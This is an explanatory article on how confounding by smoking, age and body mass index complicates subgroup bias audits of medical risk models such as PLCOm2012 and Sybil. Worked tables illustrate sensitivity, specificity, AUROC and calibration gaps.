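# Confounding by smoking, age and body mass index when auditing medical prediction models for bias

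## Risk models, subgroup audits and the meaning of confounding

A medical prediction model is a formula or computer program that uses facts about a patient to estimate the probability that the patient has a certain disease now or will develop it within a stated number of years. Doctors and screening programmes use the probability to decide whom to scan, refer or treat. An audit for bias checks whether the model makes more mistakes for some groups of patients, such as women, Black patients or people who left school early, than for others. A difference is fairly easy to find but harder to interpret, because the groups often also differ in smoking, age and body weight, and those differences can produce unequal error rates by themselves.

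Lung cancer screening is a good place to study the problem because smoking dominates the risk and there are many models. AJMC's *Lung Cancer Risk Models Are Multiplying Faster Than They Can Be Validated* (2026) describes a review that counted 91 new models for screening and for lung nodules. Few had been tested on outside data.

### From a patient to a decision

PLCOm2012 is typical of models that use patient records and questionnaires. *Evaluation of the Lung Cancer Risks at Which to Screen* (Tammemägi, Church and colleagues, 2014) describes how the formula uses eleven facts about a current or former smoker to estimate the probability of lung cancer within six years. Four concern smoking: cigarettes per day, years of smoking, whether the person still smokes and, if not, how long ago they quit. The rest are age, race or ethnicity, education, body mass index (BMI, weight in kilograms divided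 by the square of height in metres), chronic lung disease, any earlier cancer and any family history of lung cancer. For example, a white 55-year-old with a graduate degree and a BMI of 32 has none of those illnesses or family history. This person smoked 20 cigarettes a day for 30 years, or 30 pack-years (a pack-year is one pack of 20 a day for one year), and quit 14 years ago. The formula gives them a risk of 0.4%.

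Sybil instead estimates the risk of lung cancer over the next six years from a single low-dose CT scan of the chest. It needs no clinical data, such as smoking history, according to *Sybil* (2023), the paper that introduced the model. But *Fairness Evaluation of Risk Estimation Models for Lung Cancer Screening* (Gaur, Vitale and colleagues, 2025) notes that Sybil's developers could get the model to identify a person's sex, height, weight and smoking status from the image alone. So a risk factor may still influence the score when it is left off the list of inputs.

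A predicted probability affects a patient's care only when someone ties it to an action. The decision threshold is the score at or above which a patient is flagged for that action. For *Pilot feasibility study to deliver low-dose CT lung cancer screening in Scotland*, Cavers, Akram and colleagues (2026) identified people with a history of smoking from their family doctors' records, collected their risk factors by telephone, and offered a CT scan to anyone who had a PLCOm2012 risk of 1.51% or more or met either of two other criteria. Of the 608 people they assessed, 362 reached the PLCOm2012 threshold. Thresholds are also used to schedule follow-up for nodules found on a scan. Gaur and colleagues explain that, under the International Lung Screening Trial protocol, patients with a score of 6% or more from a formula called PanCan2b have another scan after three months, while those with lower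 scores wait a year or two.

People set these thresholds differently. Tammemägi and colleagues chose 1.51% because it was the level of risk above which CT screening was consistently associated with fewer lung cancer deaths than chest X-rays in a large American trial. A Norwegian screening study, described in *Evaluation of an in-use chest CT protocol in lung cancer screening*, used the same formula with a threshold of 2.6%. In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) argue that the choice should depend on the medical consequences of each kind of mistake. For instance, a threshold of 10% for advanced surgery on an ovarian tumour means accepting up to nine unnecessary operations for each operation on a cancer.

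### Measuring how well a model works

The table shows 1,000 smokers whom a screening programme followed for six years after calculating their PLCOm2012 risk. The numbers are rounded and close to what Tammemägi and colleagues found in 37,327 smokers.

| | Lung cancer within six years | No lung cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged (risk of 1.51% or more) | 16 | 330 | 346 |
| Not flagged | 4 | 650 | 654 |
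| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease whom the model flags, here 16 of 20, or 80%. Specificity is the share of patients without the disease whom it does not flag, here 650 of 980, or 66%. The other 330 are false positives. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who have the disease, here 16 of 346, or under 5%. The full data gave 80.1%, 66.2% and 4.2% for the three measures. A lower threshold catches more cancers but also flags more healthy people. When Tammemägi and colleagues used a threshold of 1.34% instead of 1.51%, sensitivity rose to 83.2% and specificity fell to 62.9%.

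Positive predictive value depends heavily on how common the disease is. Van Calster and colleagues tested a model for ovarian cancer on 894 women due for surgery, 49% of whom had a malignant tumour. At the 10% threshold, its specificity was 64%, about the same as in the table, yet 72% of the women it flagged had cancer. Most of the difference between 72% and 5% is due to how common the disease was in each group of patients rather than the quality of the two models.

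Sensitivity and specificity are steadier in this respect. Sensitivity is calculated only from patients with the disease and specificity only from patients without it, so a change in the ratio of sick to healthy patients affects neither, as *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* (2024) points out. They can change, however, if the characteristics of the sick and healthy patients change. Suppose most cancers in one town occur in 70-year-olds who have smoked heavily all their lives, and most cancers in another occur in 55-year-olds who smoked a little. PLCOm2012 will miss a larger share of cancers in the second town, because more of the people who develop cancer there had a predicted risk below 1.51%.

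All of these figures depend on the chosen threshold, but the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) does not. AUROC is the probability that a random patient with the disease has a higher score than a random patient without it, with ties counting half. The table gives 20 × 980 = 19,600 pairs of one patient with cancer and one without. If there were no ties, an AUROC of 0.80 would mean that the patient with cancer had the higher score in 15,680 of those pairs. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect ranking.

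Calibration is agreement between predicted risk and observed frequency. If a model is well calibrated, about 2 in 100 of the people it gives a 2% risk should develop the disease. A crude check is to add up everyone's predicted risk and compare the sum with the number of cases. If the 1,000 predictions behind the table added up to 15 expected cancers and 20 occurred, the ratio of expected to observed cancers would be 0.75, and the model would be underestimating risk.

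A model can rank patients well and still be badly calibrated. In an extreme example from Van Calster and colleagues, dividing every probability from the ovarian cancer model by 100 leaves its AUROC at 0.91 but puts every woman far below the threshold for advanced surgery.

### The subgroup audit

An auditor splits the test set (the patients whose data the developers kept out of the model's training) into groups by sex, race, age or education, then computes these measures in each group and compares them. Researchers also call this disaggregated evaluation. The crude gap is the difference in a measure between two groups before any adjustment.

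Gaur and colleagues audited Sybil and two other lung models in this way, using 5,911 scans from 3,492 participants in the US National Lung Screening Trial. They split the scans by sex, race and whether the participant had finished high school, and also by age, height, weight and BMI, using cut-offs they chose (61 years for age, 25 for BMI). For each group they computed the AUROC, as well as sensitivity and specificity at three thresholds that were the same for every group: the screening protocol's 6%, and the scores that gave each model 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity on the whole test set. They calculated a 95% confidence interval for each figure from 1,000 random resamples of the data, and called a gap in sensitivity or specificity substantial only if the two groups' intervals did not overlap.

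Those intervals matter because the groups of most concern are often small. Black participants contributed 188 of the scans, and only 28 of these showed a cancer. Classifying one of those 28 scans differently would change the sensitivity for Black participants by almost four percentage points, compared with a fifth of a point for White participants, who had 530 malignant scans.

The auditor's choice of measures also matters. The AUROC for women depends only on how the model ranks women against each other, so it would not change if the model halved every woman's score. But fewer women would then reach the threshold, and the model would miss more of their cancers. Checking calibration within each group would reveal the error. *Performance of Lung Cancer Risk Prediction Models*, by Feng, Guida and colleagues, compared both calibration and discrimination (how well a model separates future cases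 from everyone else) for 16 lung cancer models across four racial and ethnic groups, in 641,830 Americans with a history of smoking.

### When one group smokes more

A confounder is a factor that differs between the groups and also affects the outcome or the model's errors, so it can produce a gap by itself. Smoking is a simple example. Suppose groups A and B each contain 1,000 people without lung cancer. Group A has 700 heavy smokers and 300 light smokers, while group B has 300 heavy smokers and 700 light smokers. The model does not use group membership, and in both groups it wrongly flags 60% of the heavy smokers and 10% of the light smokers.

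Group A therefore has 420 + 30 = 450 false positives and a specificity of 55%, while group B has 180 + 70 = 250 false positives and a specificity of 75%. The crude gap is 20 percentage points. The adjusted gap is the difference that remains when an auditor compares groups at the same level or mix of chosen risk factors. Here it is zero, because heavy smokers have the same specificity in both groups, and so do light smokers. Smoking produces the crude gap only because both parts of the definition hold. If the groups had smoked equally, or if the model had flagged healthy heavy and light smokers at the same rate, smoking could not have created a gap in specificity.

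Real groups rarely differ in only one way. *Lung cancer screening models show variable performance across populations* (Wong, 2026) reports that, in the study by Feng and colleagues, 51% of Black participants were current smokers, compared with 24–33% in the other groups. Black participants were also younger, with an average age of 59.5 years compared with 61 to 63. More smoking raises predicted risk and younger age lowers it, and one cannot tell from these figures alone which effect is larger.

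The direction also depends on the disease. Age raises the risk of lung cancer, heart disease and type 2 diabetes. Among the smokers Tammemägi and colleagues studied, 1.3% of those under 65 and 2.7% of those aged 65 or over developed lung cancer within six years. Smoking is the main cause of lung cancer and a major cause of heart disease, and it raises the risk of diabetes more modestly. A high BMI is associated with more heart disease and much more diabetes, but *Screening for lung cancer with computed tomography*, a protocol for the Canadian Task Force on Preventive Health Care, lists a lower BMI among the factors that raise a person's PLCOm2012 risk. This last association need not be causal, since smokers tend to weigh less and undiagnosed illness can cause weight loss. Other things being equal, a group with a higher average BMI will therefore tend to have more false positives from a diabetes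 model and fewer from PLCOm2012.

A factor that could explain a performance gap between subgroups is not necessarily its cause. *Retrieval-Augmented Multimodal Language Model with Heterogeneous Evidence Integration for Clinical Prognosis* (2026) reports that its model's AUROC tended to be lower in subgroups where the outcome was more common, with a correlation of −0.78. The paper describes this as consistent with differences in the distribution of risk factors within each group, and rightly does not present it as proof. There is also a dispute about whether smoking should count as a confounder or as a mediator, a route by which social position leads to disease.

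### Three questions that are easy to run together

People who say that a model is biased against a group may mean that the disease is more common in that group, that the model is wrong more often for that group, or that the model gives similar patients different predictions depending on their group.

Disease prevalence can be measured by counting cases, without a model. In the scans that Gaur and colleagues used, men had smoked more than women (a median of 55 pack-years against 46), yet about 10% of scans showed cancer in each sex. A model's error rates can still differ between groups with the same prevalence, and a difference in prevalence does not by itself show that a model is biased.

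A subgroup audit measures how often the model errs in each group. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) argue in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* that auditors commonly make a mistake by taking a crude gap between groups as evidence of unfairness. Even the best possible predictor will generally perform unequally across groups whose risk factors differ.

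Testing whether the model treats similar patients differently requires comparing similar patients across groups. Under Pfohl and colleagues' definition, a factor explains a gap between groups if scores and outcomes no longer depend on group among patients at the same level of that factor. Smoking explains the gap between groups A and B above in this sense, because the model errs more often in group A but treats heavy smokers from both groups the same way.

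Confounding can also hide a gap between groups, which auditors are more likely to miss. With the same two groups, the model might still wrongly flag 60% of healthy heavy smokers and 10% of healthy light smokers in group A, but 80% and 30% in group B. Group B would then have 240 + 210 = 450 false positives, the same number as group A. Specificity would be 55% in both groups and the crude gap would be zero, even though a healthy person in group B would be 20 percentage points more likely to be flagged than a healthy person in group A who smokes as much.

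## How an accurate model can have unequal error rates

The smoking example assumed that a model wrongly flags 60% of healthy heavy smokers and 10% of healthy light smokers. A better model often would not have closed the gap, because a model can correctly estimate the risk for every kind of patient it distinguishes and still have quite different error rates in two groups.

### The same risks in different proportions

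Suppose a model uses smoking, age and BMI to sort people into three strata, with a 1%, 5% or 20% risk of lung cancer within six years. A stratum is a subset of patients who share a level of a risk factor, or here of all three combined. The model is calibrated in two new groups, A and B, so in each group 20 of every 100 people with a predicted risk of 20% develop cancer. A screening programme flags anyone with a predicted risk above 10%, which is only the top stratum. Each group has 1,000 people, but group A has more older people and heavy smokers.

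| Predicted risk | Flagged | A: people | A: cancer | A: no cancer | B: people | B: cancer | B: no cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No | 200 | 2 | 198 | 500 | 5 | 495 |
| 5% | No | 300 | 15 | 285 | 300 | 15 | 285 |
| 20% | Yes | 500 | 100 | 400 | 200 | 40 | 160 |
| Total | | 1,000 | 117 | 883 | 1,000 | 60 | 940 |

Sensitivity is 85.5% in group A (100 of 117) and 66.7% in group B (40 of 60). Specificity is 54.7% in group A (483 of 883) and 83.0% in group B (780 of 940). Positive predictive value is 20% in both groups.

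AUROC is the share of pairs of one person with cancer and one without in which the person with cancer has the higher score, counting each tie as half. Group A has 117 × 883 = 103,311 such pairs. The person with cancer has the higher score in 100 × 483 + 15 × 198 = 51,270 of them, and the scores tie in 2 × 198 + 15 × 285 + 100 × 400 = 44,671. The AUROC is therefore (51,270 + 44,671 / 2) / 103,311 = 0.71. The same calculation for group B gives 45,200 / 56,400 = 0.80. Group A's AUROC is lower mainly because half its members share the top score, including 100 who will develop cancer and 400 who will not.

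An auditor would therefore report crude gaps of 19 percentage points in sensitivity, 28 points in specificity and 0.09 in AUROC. These gaps do not all favor the same group, because the model misses a larger share of the cancers in group B but sends a larger share of the healthy people in group A for unnecessary scans.

There is no gap between the groups within any stratum. The model flags everyone in the top stratum, so its sensitivity there is 100% and its specificity is 0% in both groups. It flags nobody in the lower two strata, so its sensitivity there is 0% and its specificity is 100%. AUROC is 0.5 in every stratum because everyone in a stratum has the same score. The crude gaps come entirely from the different proportions of each group in each stratum. The top stratum contains 85% of group A's cancers, compared with 67% of group B's.

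The positive predictive values happen to be equal because only one stratum lies above the threshold. If the programme lowered the threshold to 3%, it would also flag the middle stratum, and 115 of 800 flagged people in group A (14.4%) would have cancer, compared with 55 of 500 (11.0%) in group B.

### Why better predictions do not remove the gap

Pfohl and colleagues give the general result. Suppose two groups have different mixes of risk factors, but people with the same risk factors have the same chance of disease in either group. The best possible model predicts exactly that chance for each person. It is then calibrated within each group, but its sensitivity and specificity can still differ between groups. More training data would not help, because the model is already as good as the risk factors allow. If people with the same risk factors have different chances of disease depending on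 their group, the model needs the patient's group as an input to be calibrated for everyone, and even then its error rates can differ between groups.

An accurate model's error rates can differ between groups, and they usually do. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues, 2023) sets out the main mathematical definitions of fairness and analyses what each implies for decisions. It includes a theorem that applying the best single threshold to everyone's true risk produces unequal false positive rates for almost every set of group risk distributions. "Almost every" has a technical meaning here. Exceptions exist, but a tiny change in either group's distribution makes the rates unequal, so one would not expect to find an exception in real data.

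Economists and statisticians call this the problem of inframarginality. The margin is the threshold, and a common idea of fairness is that it should be the same for everyone. Sensitivity and specificity average over everyone above or below the threshold, not just people near it, so they change with how many people in each group have a risk far from it.

To illustrate the problem, Corbett-Davies and colleagues estimated diabetes risk from age, BMI and race for about 15,000 American adults in a national health survey, and applied the same 1.5% screening threshold to everyone. Diabetes was more common among Asian Americans (11%) than among White Americans (9%). The false positive rate, which is 100% minus specificity, was 79% for Asian Americans and 67% for White Americans.

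This case is more complicated than that of groups A and B because diabetes is more common in Asian patients than in White patients of the same age and BMI, which is why the model includes race. Differences in age and body weight may therefore not explain the whole 12-point gap, and comparing people of the same age and BMI may not remove it. The example does show that a large gap can occur even when the predicted risks are accurate and the threshold is the same for everyone.

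Using a different threshold for each group could bring the error rates closer together. In the worked example, the programme could raise group B's sensitivity by also flagging its middle stratum. This would find 15 more cancers but add 285 false positives, or 19 for each cancer, whereas a threshold of 10% means accepting no more than nine. People in group A with the same 5% risk would not be scanned. Corbett-Davies and colleagues make the same point about diabetes, where screening the same proportion of each group would require thresholds of 2.2% for Asian Americans and 1% for White Americans. These thresholds would leave out some higher-risk Asian Americans and test some White Americans who are unlikely to benefit.

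I don't read this as proof that a single threshold is always right, and neither do its proponents. In an earlier paper of the same name, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) accept that separate thresholds may be justified when the same mistake does more harm in one group than in another, or when capacity is too limited to treat everyone who would benefit.

### Prevalence and risk-factor mix are different things

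Auditors often prefer sensitivity, specificity and AUROC to accuracy (the share of all patients whom the model classifies correctly) because, unlike accuracy, they do not depend on the ratio of sick to healthy patients. But these measures are still not always comparable between groups, as an example with two more groups of 1,000 people shows.

Group C has the same prevalence as group B, 6%, but fewer people at either extreme: 200 with a risk of 1%, 680 with a risk of 5% and 120 with a risk of 20%. The model is still calibrated. Group D has twice as many cancers as group B, but people with cancer have the same distribution of scores in both groups, and so do people without cancer.

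| | Group A | Group B | Group C | Group D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 11.7% | 6.0% | 6.0% | 12.0% |
| Sensitivity | 85.5% | 66.7% | 40.0% | 66.7% |
| Specificity | 54.7% | 83.0% | 89.8% | 83.0% |
| AUROC | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Positive predictive value | 20% | 20% | 20% | 35% |
| Accuracy | 58.3% | 82.0% | 86.8% | 81.0% |
| Cancer among people with a predicted risk of 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 35% |

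Groups B and D differ only in prevalence. Their sensitivity, specificity and AUROC are identical, but their positive predictive value and calibration differ. A similar pattern can occur when the disease produces the evidence that the model uses. If tumours look the same on a scan in two groups but are more common in one, a scan-based model may detect the same share of tumours in both groups while underestimating the risk in the group where they are more common. Pfohl and colleagues call this label shift.

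Groups B and C have the same prevalence, but sensitivity is lower in group C (40.0% vs. 66.7%), as is AUROC (0.70 vs. 0.80). As with the two towns described earlier, sensitivity depends on which people get the disease. Most cancers in group C occur in people at moderate risk, whom the model correctly places below the threshold.

Kleinberg and colleagues proved that if a risk score is calibrated in two groups with different disease prevalence, and prediction is imperfect, the groups must differ in average score among the sick, among the healthy, or both. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (Elzayn and Goldin, 2026) turns this result into an equation. For a model that is calibrated in the population as a whole, a weighted sum of three differences between the groups equals the model's mean squared error multiplied by the difference between one group's share of the sick and its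 share of the healthy. The three differences are in average score among the sick, in average score among the healthy, and in how often people with the same score get the disease. Each weight depends on how many people the difference concerns and how evenly the two groups are represented.

The mean squared error for groups A and B together is 0.074. Group A contains 66.1% of the sick people and 48.4% of the healthy ones, a difference of 0.177, so the total is 0.074 × 0.177, or about 0.013. Calibration is perfect in both groups and contributes nothing to this total, so all of it comes from unequal scores. Healthy people have an average score of 10.9% in group A and 5.4% in group B, while sick people average 17.8% in group A and 14.7% in group B. A more accurate model would have a smaller total, which is why Elzayn and Goldin regard accuracy and fairness as complements in this setting.

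The theorem shows that equal prevalence makes equal scores possible for a calibrated model, but it gives no reason to expect them. Groups B and C have equal prevalence, and the total is zero only because two differences cancel. Sick people have a higher average score in group B (14.7% against 10.9%), and healthy people have a slightly lower one (5.4% against 5.7%).

The model can use only the risk factors that were recorded, which I think matters more for audits than the theorem does. As Corbett-Davies and Goel explain, prevalence fixes the average of a group's risk distribution, but its spread depends on how informative the recorded factors are. Group C could consist of the same kinds of people as group B, with worse records. If smoking histories were missing for 300 of the people in group B with a 1% risk and 80 of those with a 20% risk, the model could not tell these 380 people apart.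 They would have 3 + 16 = 19 cancers between them, so a calibrated model would give each of them a risk of 5%. Group B would then have the same predicted risks as group C, and the programme would find 24 cancers instead of 40. The model would be perfectly calibrated, with no gap within any recorded stratum, even though the programme would have found 16 more cancers with better records.

### AUROC and the spread of risk

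AUROC measures how well a model separates people who get ill from people who stay well, which is easier when their risks are far apart. Stern (2023) argues in *Alternatives to the ROC Curve AUC and C-statistic for Risk Prediction Models* that, for a model that predicts future disease, the distribution of risk in the population determines the scores of both groups. Wider distributions produce higher AUROCs.

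In *Model-based ROC (mROC) curve*, Sadatsafavi, Saha-Chaudhuri and Petkau (2020) illustrate the size of the effect with a model that uses a single risk factor with a bell-shaped distribution. In the original population, the model is correct and has an AUROC of 0.740. When they halve the standard deviation of the risk factor but leave its effect on the disease unchanged, the model is still correct, but its AUROC falls to 0.641. When they instead keep the original distribution and halve the risk factor's effect, the model exaggerates differences in risk, and the AUROC is again 0.641. An auditor who saw only the AUROC could not tell whether the risk factor varied less in the population or the model was faulty.

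Sadatsafavi and colleagues propose telling them apart by calculating the AUROC that the model would have in a group if its predictions there were correct. This requires only the predicted risks. A patient with a predicted risk of 20% counts as a fifth of a case and four-fifths of a non-case. (The figures of 0.71 and 0.80 for groups A and B came from the same reasoning.) The auditor then compares this expected AUROC with the one calculated from the patients' actual outcomes. Both fall when only the spread of the risk factor changes, but when the model is faulty, the observed AUROC falls while the expected one stays at 0.740.

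The two influences can also offset each other, as Nieboer, van der Ploeg and Steyerberg (2016) found in simulations in *Assessing Discriminative Performance at External Validation of Clinical Prediction Models*. They applied a model with an AUROC of 0.92 to a new population in which the risk factor varied more but had a weaker effect. The AUROC was still 0.92, but a correct model would have reached 0.96 with that much variation, so the greater variation had hidden a fault in the model.

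They then tested a model that predicts death within six months of a brain injury. Its AUROC was 0.71 in the trial used to develop it and ranged from 0.64 to 0.85 in 14 other studies. In one study it was 0.68. A correct model would have scored 0.69 on those patients, so their narrower range of risk accounted for about two-thirds of the drop from 0.71. In another study it was 0.72, slightly better than in the original trial, but a correct model would have scored 0.77. Nieboer and colleagues compared studies, but the same calculation applies to any two sets of patients, including sexes or racial groups.

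### Fifteen hidden subgroups

The choice of measure makes a large difference in an audit by Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026), *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*. They trained a model to detect an enlarged heart on chest X-rays, using a dataset of 223,228 images. They compared the sexes, races and age groups in the records, and also used an algorithm to sort the 22,281 test images into 15 clusters of similar images. Accuracy ranged from 0.61 to 0.92 across the clusters, a wider range than across the recorded groups.

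However, the share of images with an enlarged heart ranged from 0.08 to 0.61 across clusters. Over the whole test set, the model had a sensitivity of 0.47 and a specificity of 0.94, so it was right much more often about hearts that were not enlarged. Even if sensitivity and specificity had been the same in every cluster, accuracy would have been about 0.90 at a prevalence of 0.08 and about 0.65 at a prevalence of 0.61. Differences in prevalence alone could therefore account for most of the range in accuracy.

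Bissoto and colleagues addressed this by noting that the clusters also differed widely in sensitivity (0.10 to 0.98) and in AUROC (0.67 to 0.89). Neither measure depends on prevalence, so they concluded that prevalence alone could not explain the differences. That conclusion is correct, but groups B and C had the same prevalence and still differed in both measures under a perfectly calibrated model, so the clusters' results do not rule out differences in the mix of patients.

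The results are also harder to interpret because the algorithm formed the clusters using the model's own predictions as well as image features. In the cluster with the lowest accuracy, the model called nearly every image positive. Its sensitivity there was 0.98 and its specificity 0.02, much like the top stratum in the worked example, where they were 100% and 0% in both groups. Grouping patients with high scores produces figures like these whether or not the scores are accurate. About 61% of the images in this cluster showed an enlarged heart. Comparing that share with the average predicted probability would show whether the model overestimated the risk.

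The method is still useful. The model found only about 10% of the enlarged hearts in one cluster, which consisted largely of men with a high BMI. Whatever the cause, a doctor would want to know that before trusting a negative result, and Bissoto and colleagues sensibly suggest having a person check such images. The large gaps are good reasons to investigate, but they do not yet measure bias.

### What to report for the crude gap

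For each group, an auditor should report the number of patients and cases, sensitivity and specificity at the threshold doctors will use, positive predictive value, AUROC and calibration. Accuracy adds little because it is an average of sensitivity and specificity, weighted by prevalence. Positive predictive value is included because a flagged patient would want to know the probability that they have the disease. Van Calster and colleagues point out that sensitivity describes only people known to have the disease, and nobody knows who they are when the prediction is made.

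Calibration is the most useful of these measures for interpreting the others, because a different mix of risk factors does not by itself change it when the model is right about each kind of patient. Suppose the model wrongly gave a risk of 20% to everyone in group B whose true risk is 5%. Group B's sensitivity would rise to 91.7% and its specificity would fall to 52.7%, compared with 85.5% and 54.7% in group A. The crude gaps would almost disappear, and an auditor who looked only at error rates might miss the mistake. Checking calibration would reveal it, because only 11% of the people in group B with a predicted risk of 20% would develop cancer.

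The reverse problem arises in the diabetes example. When Corbett-Davies and colleagues left race out of the model, it underestimated risk for Asian patients and overestimated it for White patients. At a nominal threshold of 1.5%, the actual risk was about 3% for Asian patients and 1% for White patients. Error rates are bad at detecting this kind of difference in how patients at the threshold are treated.

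Calibration can also show that risk-factor mix explains at most part of a difference in performance between groups. *Retrieval-Augmented Multimodal Language Model with Heterogeneous Evidence Integration for Clinical Prognosis* reports results by age band, in which the share of positive cases rises from 0.265 to 0.599 and AUROC falls from 0.93 to 0.87. A change in mix could produce this pattern even if the model were correct. But the average difference between predicted and observed risk also rises, from 0.10 in the youngest band to 0.17 in the oldest. A model that was equally accurate for everyone should not show this increase. The cause remains uncertain because the evaluation used a sample of cases rather than a natural population, which may itself have affected calibration.

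A model can pass a calibration test and still serve a group badly. If it gave every member of group B the group's average risk of 6%, it would be perfectly calibrated but would flag nobody and miss all 60 cancers. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020), a philosophical paper that argues against equal false positive rates as a measure of fairness, accepts that people can reasonably complain if a procedure exposes them to more risk of error than necessary, even when it is calibrated. AUROC would reveal the problem, since it would be 0.5 in group B.

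Van Calster and colleagues recommend a calibration plot, which shows observed against predicted risk across the whole range, because a single average can hide overestimates at one end and underestimates at the other. They also suggest separate plots for subgroups, but some subgroups may be too small for this. In the lung screening audit, there were 28 cancers among Black participants. Chance alone can shift a count of that size by about ten in either direction, and splitting the cases among several levels of risk leaves few in each. For such a group, the data may only support a comparison of total expected and observed cases, with a confidence interval.

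Their other two recommendations also help in comparing groups. One is a plot of predicted risks for people with and without the disease, which in a subgroup audit would show directly how far the groups' risk distributions differ. The other is net benefit, which is the share of patients who are true positives minus the share who are false positives, with the latter scaled by the harm of a false alarm. At a threshold of 10%, nine false positives cancel out one true positive. Net benefit is then 0.100 − 0.400/9 = 0.056 in group A and 0.040 − 0.160/9 = 0.022 in group B. Each value is best compared with the same group's net benefit without the model, rather than with the other group's value, since net benefit can never exceed a group's prevalence. Flagging nobody has a net benefit of zero, and flagging everybody would give 0.019 in group A and −0.044 in group B, so both groups are better off with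 the model despite their unequal error rates.

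## Deciding whether to adjust for smoking, age and body mass index

To find out whether a crude gap arises because the groups have different mixes of patients, an auditor compares similar patients from each group. The auditor must first decide what counts as similar, and that decision can change the size of the adjusted gap and even its direction.

Suppose a lung cancer screening programme tests a model on 1,000 healthy people who left school early and 1,000 healthy people who stayed on. The early leavers smoke more. They are also younger, but only because the programme recruited them through their workplaces. The model does not use education.

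| Age and smoking | Wrongly flagged | Left early: people | Left early: false positives | Stayed on: people | Stayed on: false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Younger, light smoker | 10% | 240 | 24 | 280 | 28 |
| Younger, heavy smoker | 40% | 360 | 144 | 120 | 48 |
| Older, light smoker | 30% | 160 | 48 | 420 | 126 |
| Older, heavy smoker | 60% | 240 | 144 | 180 | 108 |
| Total | | 1,000 | 360 | 1,000 | 310 |

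The false positive rate is 36% for early leavers and 31% for the others, a crude gap of 5 percentage points. Adjusting only for age widens the gap to 9 points, with rates of 28% and 19% among younger people and 48% and 39% among older people. Adjusting only for smoking reverses the gap, so that early leavers have a rate 4 points lower among both heavy smokers (48% against 52%) and light smokers (18% against 22%). Adjusting for both factors removes the gap.

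All four figures are correct. The crude gap of 5 points shows which group gets more false alarms in this programme. The 9-point gap shows how large the difference would be if the programme enrolled both groups at the same ages. The gap of zero shows that the model treats people of the same age and smoking history alike. The reversed gap is of little use because it removes a difference in smoking that exists outside the programme but keeps a difference in age that the recruiters created.

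### Confounders and mediators

The table alone is not enough to decide which of these figures to prefer, because it contains nothing about why the groups differ. The programme might instead have recruited early leavers at stop-smoking clinics, and they might have been younger for a reason that also held in the wider population. Every number could be the same, but adjusting for smoking alone would then be sensible.

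Epidemiologists set out such assumptions in a causal graph, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. In the strict sense, a confounder is a common cause of the two things being compared, while a mediator lies on the path from one to the other. If leaving school early makes people more likely to smoke, and smoking causes cancer, smoking is a mediator between education and cancer.

Auditors usually use a looser definition, under which smoking is a confounder whether or not it is a mediator, so they cannot use that label alone to decide whether to adjust for it. The strict definition also fits sex and race poorly, because few things that affect a person's cancer risk also cause their sex or race. Pfohl and colleagues deal with this by drawing a two-headed arrow between group and risk factors to represent unrecorded causes that differ between groups.

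### A graph for each factor

The way people are recruited often affects the ages in each group, and age affects both the disease and the model's score. In that case, adjusting for age is usually reasonable because group membership did not cause the age difference, and failing to adjust can hide a problem. *Meaningful causal decompositions in health equity research* (Jackson, 2019) gives the example of racial differences in the control of high blood pressure in the United States. Black patients are typically younger than White patients, and blood pressure is harder to control at older ages, so a comparison that ignored age would understate the disparity.

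There are exceptions. If members of one group tend to die younger, a difference in age may itself be a result of disadvantage. Jackson also notes that health services can respond to the needs of older people, so failing to do so might be unfair even though nobody can change a patient's age. He suggests that not adjusting for such factors makes most sense when the disadvantaged group is worse off on them. That rule tends to produce the larger disparity whichever group is older. It may be a good way to avoid missing an injustice, but auditors who follow it should state that they used it.

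Sometimes age defines the groups. Gaur and colleagues found that, at the threshold giving 90% sensitivity overall, all three lung models had specificity 7 to 12 points lower for participants over 61. They did not look for confounders because age is an established risk factor. That is a good reason for older people to have higher scores, but it does not show that a specificity gap of this size is right. Comparing predicted with observed risk in each age group would help to show whether it is.

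Social position affects smoking, which in turn affects both lung cancer and the model's score. Social position may also affect cancer through dusty work or polluted air. Adjusting for smoking blocks the path through smoking and leaves the others open. This helps show whether a model treats similar smokers alike, but not whether it makes more mistakes for poorer people.

Recruitment can also affect the differences in smoking between groups in a dataset. The National Lung Screening Trial accepted only people aged 55 to 74 with at least 30 pack-years of smoking, and Gaur and colleagues point out that women and Black Americans are less likely to reach that level. The women in the trial had therefore smoked more than most women who smoke. The difference in smoking between the trial's men and women partly reflects these entry criteria and may not match the difference among smokers generally.

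BMI is the most complicated of the three. For diabetes, social position affects diet and physical activity, which affect BMI and, through it, the risk of disease. For lung cancer, causation may also run in reverse, because an undiagnosed cancer can lower BMI. Adjusting for BMI would then group people who had lost weight because of cancer with people who had always been thin.

The same BMI can also carry a different risk in different ethnic groups, as in the American diabetes example. *Ethnicity-specific BMI cutoffs for obesity based on type 2 diabetes risk in England* (Caleyachetty and colleagues, 2021) used the health records of about 1.5 million adults. After adjustment for age and sex, South Asian adults with a BMI of 23.9 developed type 2 diabetes at the same rate as White adults with a BMI of 30.

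Suppose a simple diabetes model flags everyone with a BMI of 27 or more. It treats South Asian and White patients with the same BMI identically, so an auditor who adjusted for BMI would find no gap in the share flagged. But a South Asian patient with a BMI of 23.9 has the same risk as a White patient with a BMI of 30, and the model flags only the White patient. Whether the auditor finds a gap therefore depends on whether they compare patients with the same BMI or patients with the same risk.

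The audit by Gaur and colleagues used a BMI cut-off of 25, the World Health Organization's boundary between normal weight and overweight. Only 72 of the scans came from Asian participants, so a lower boundary for that group would have made little difference. A lower boundary could matter a great deal in a diabetes audit in a city with a large South Asian population.

### Clinical need and allowable differences

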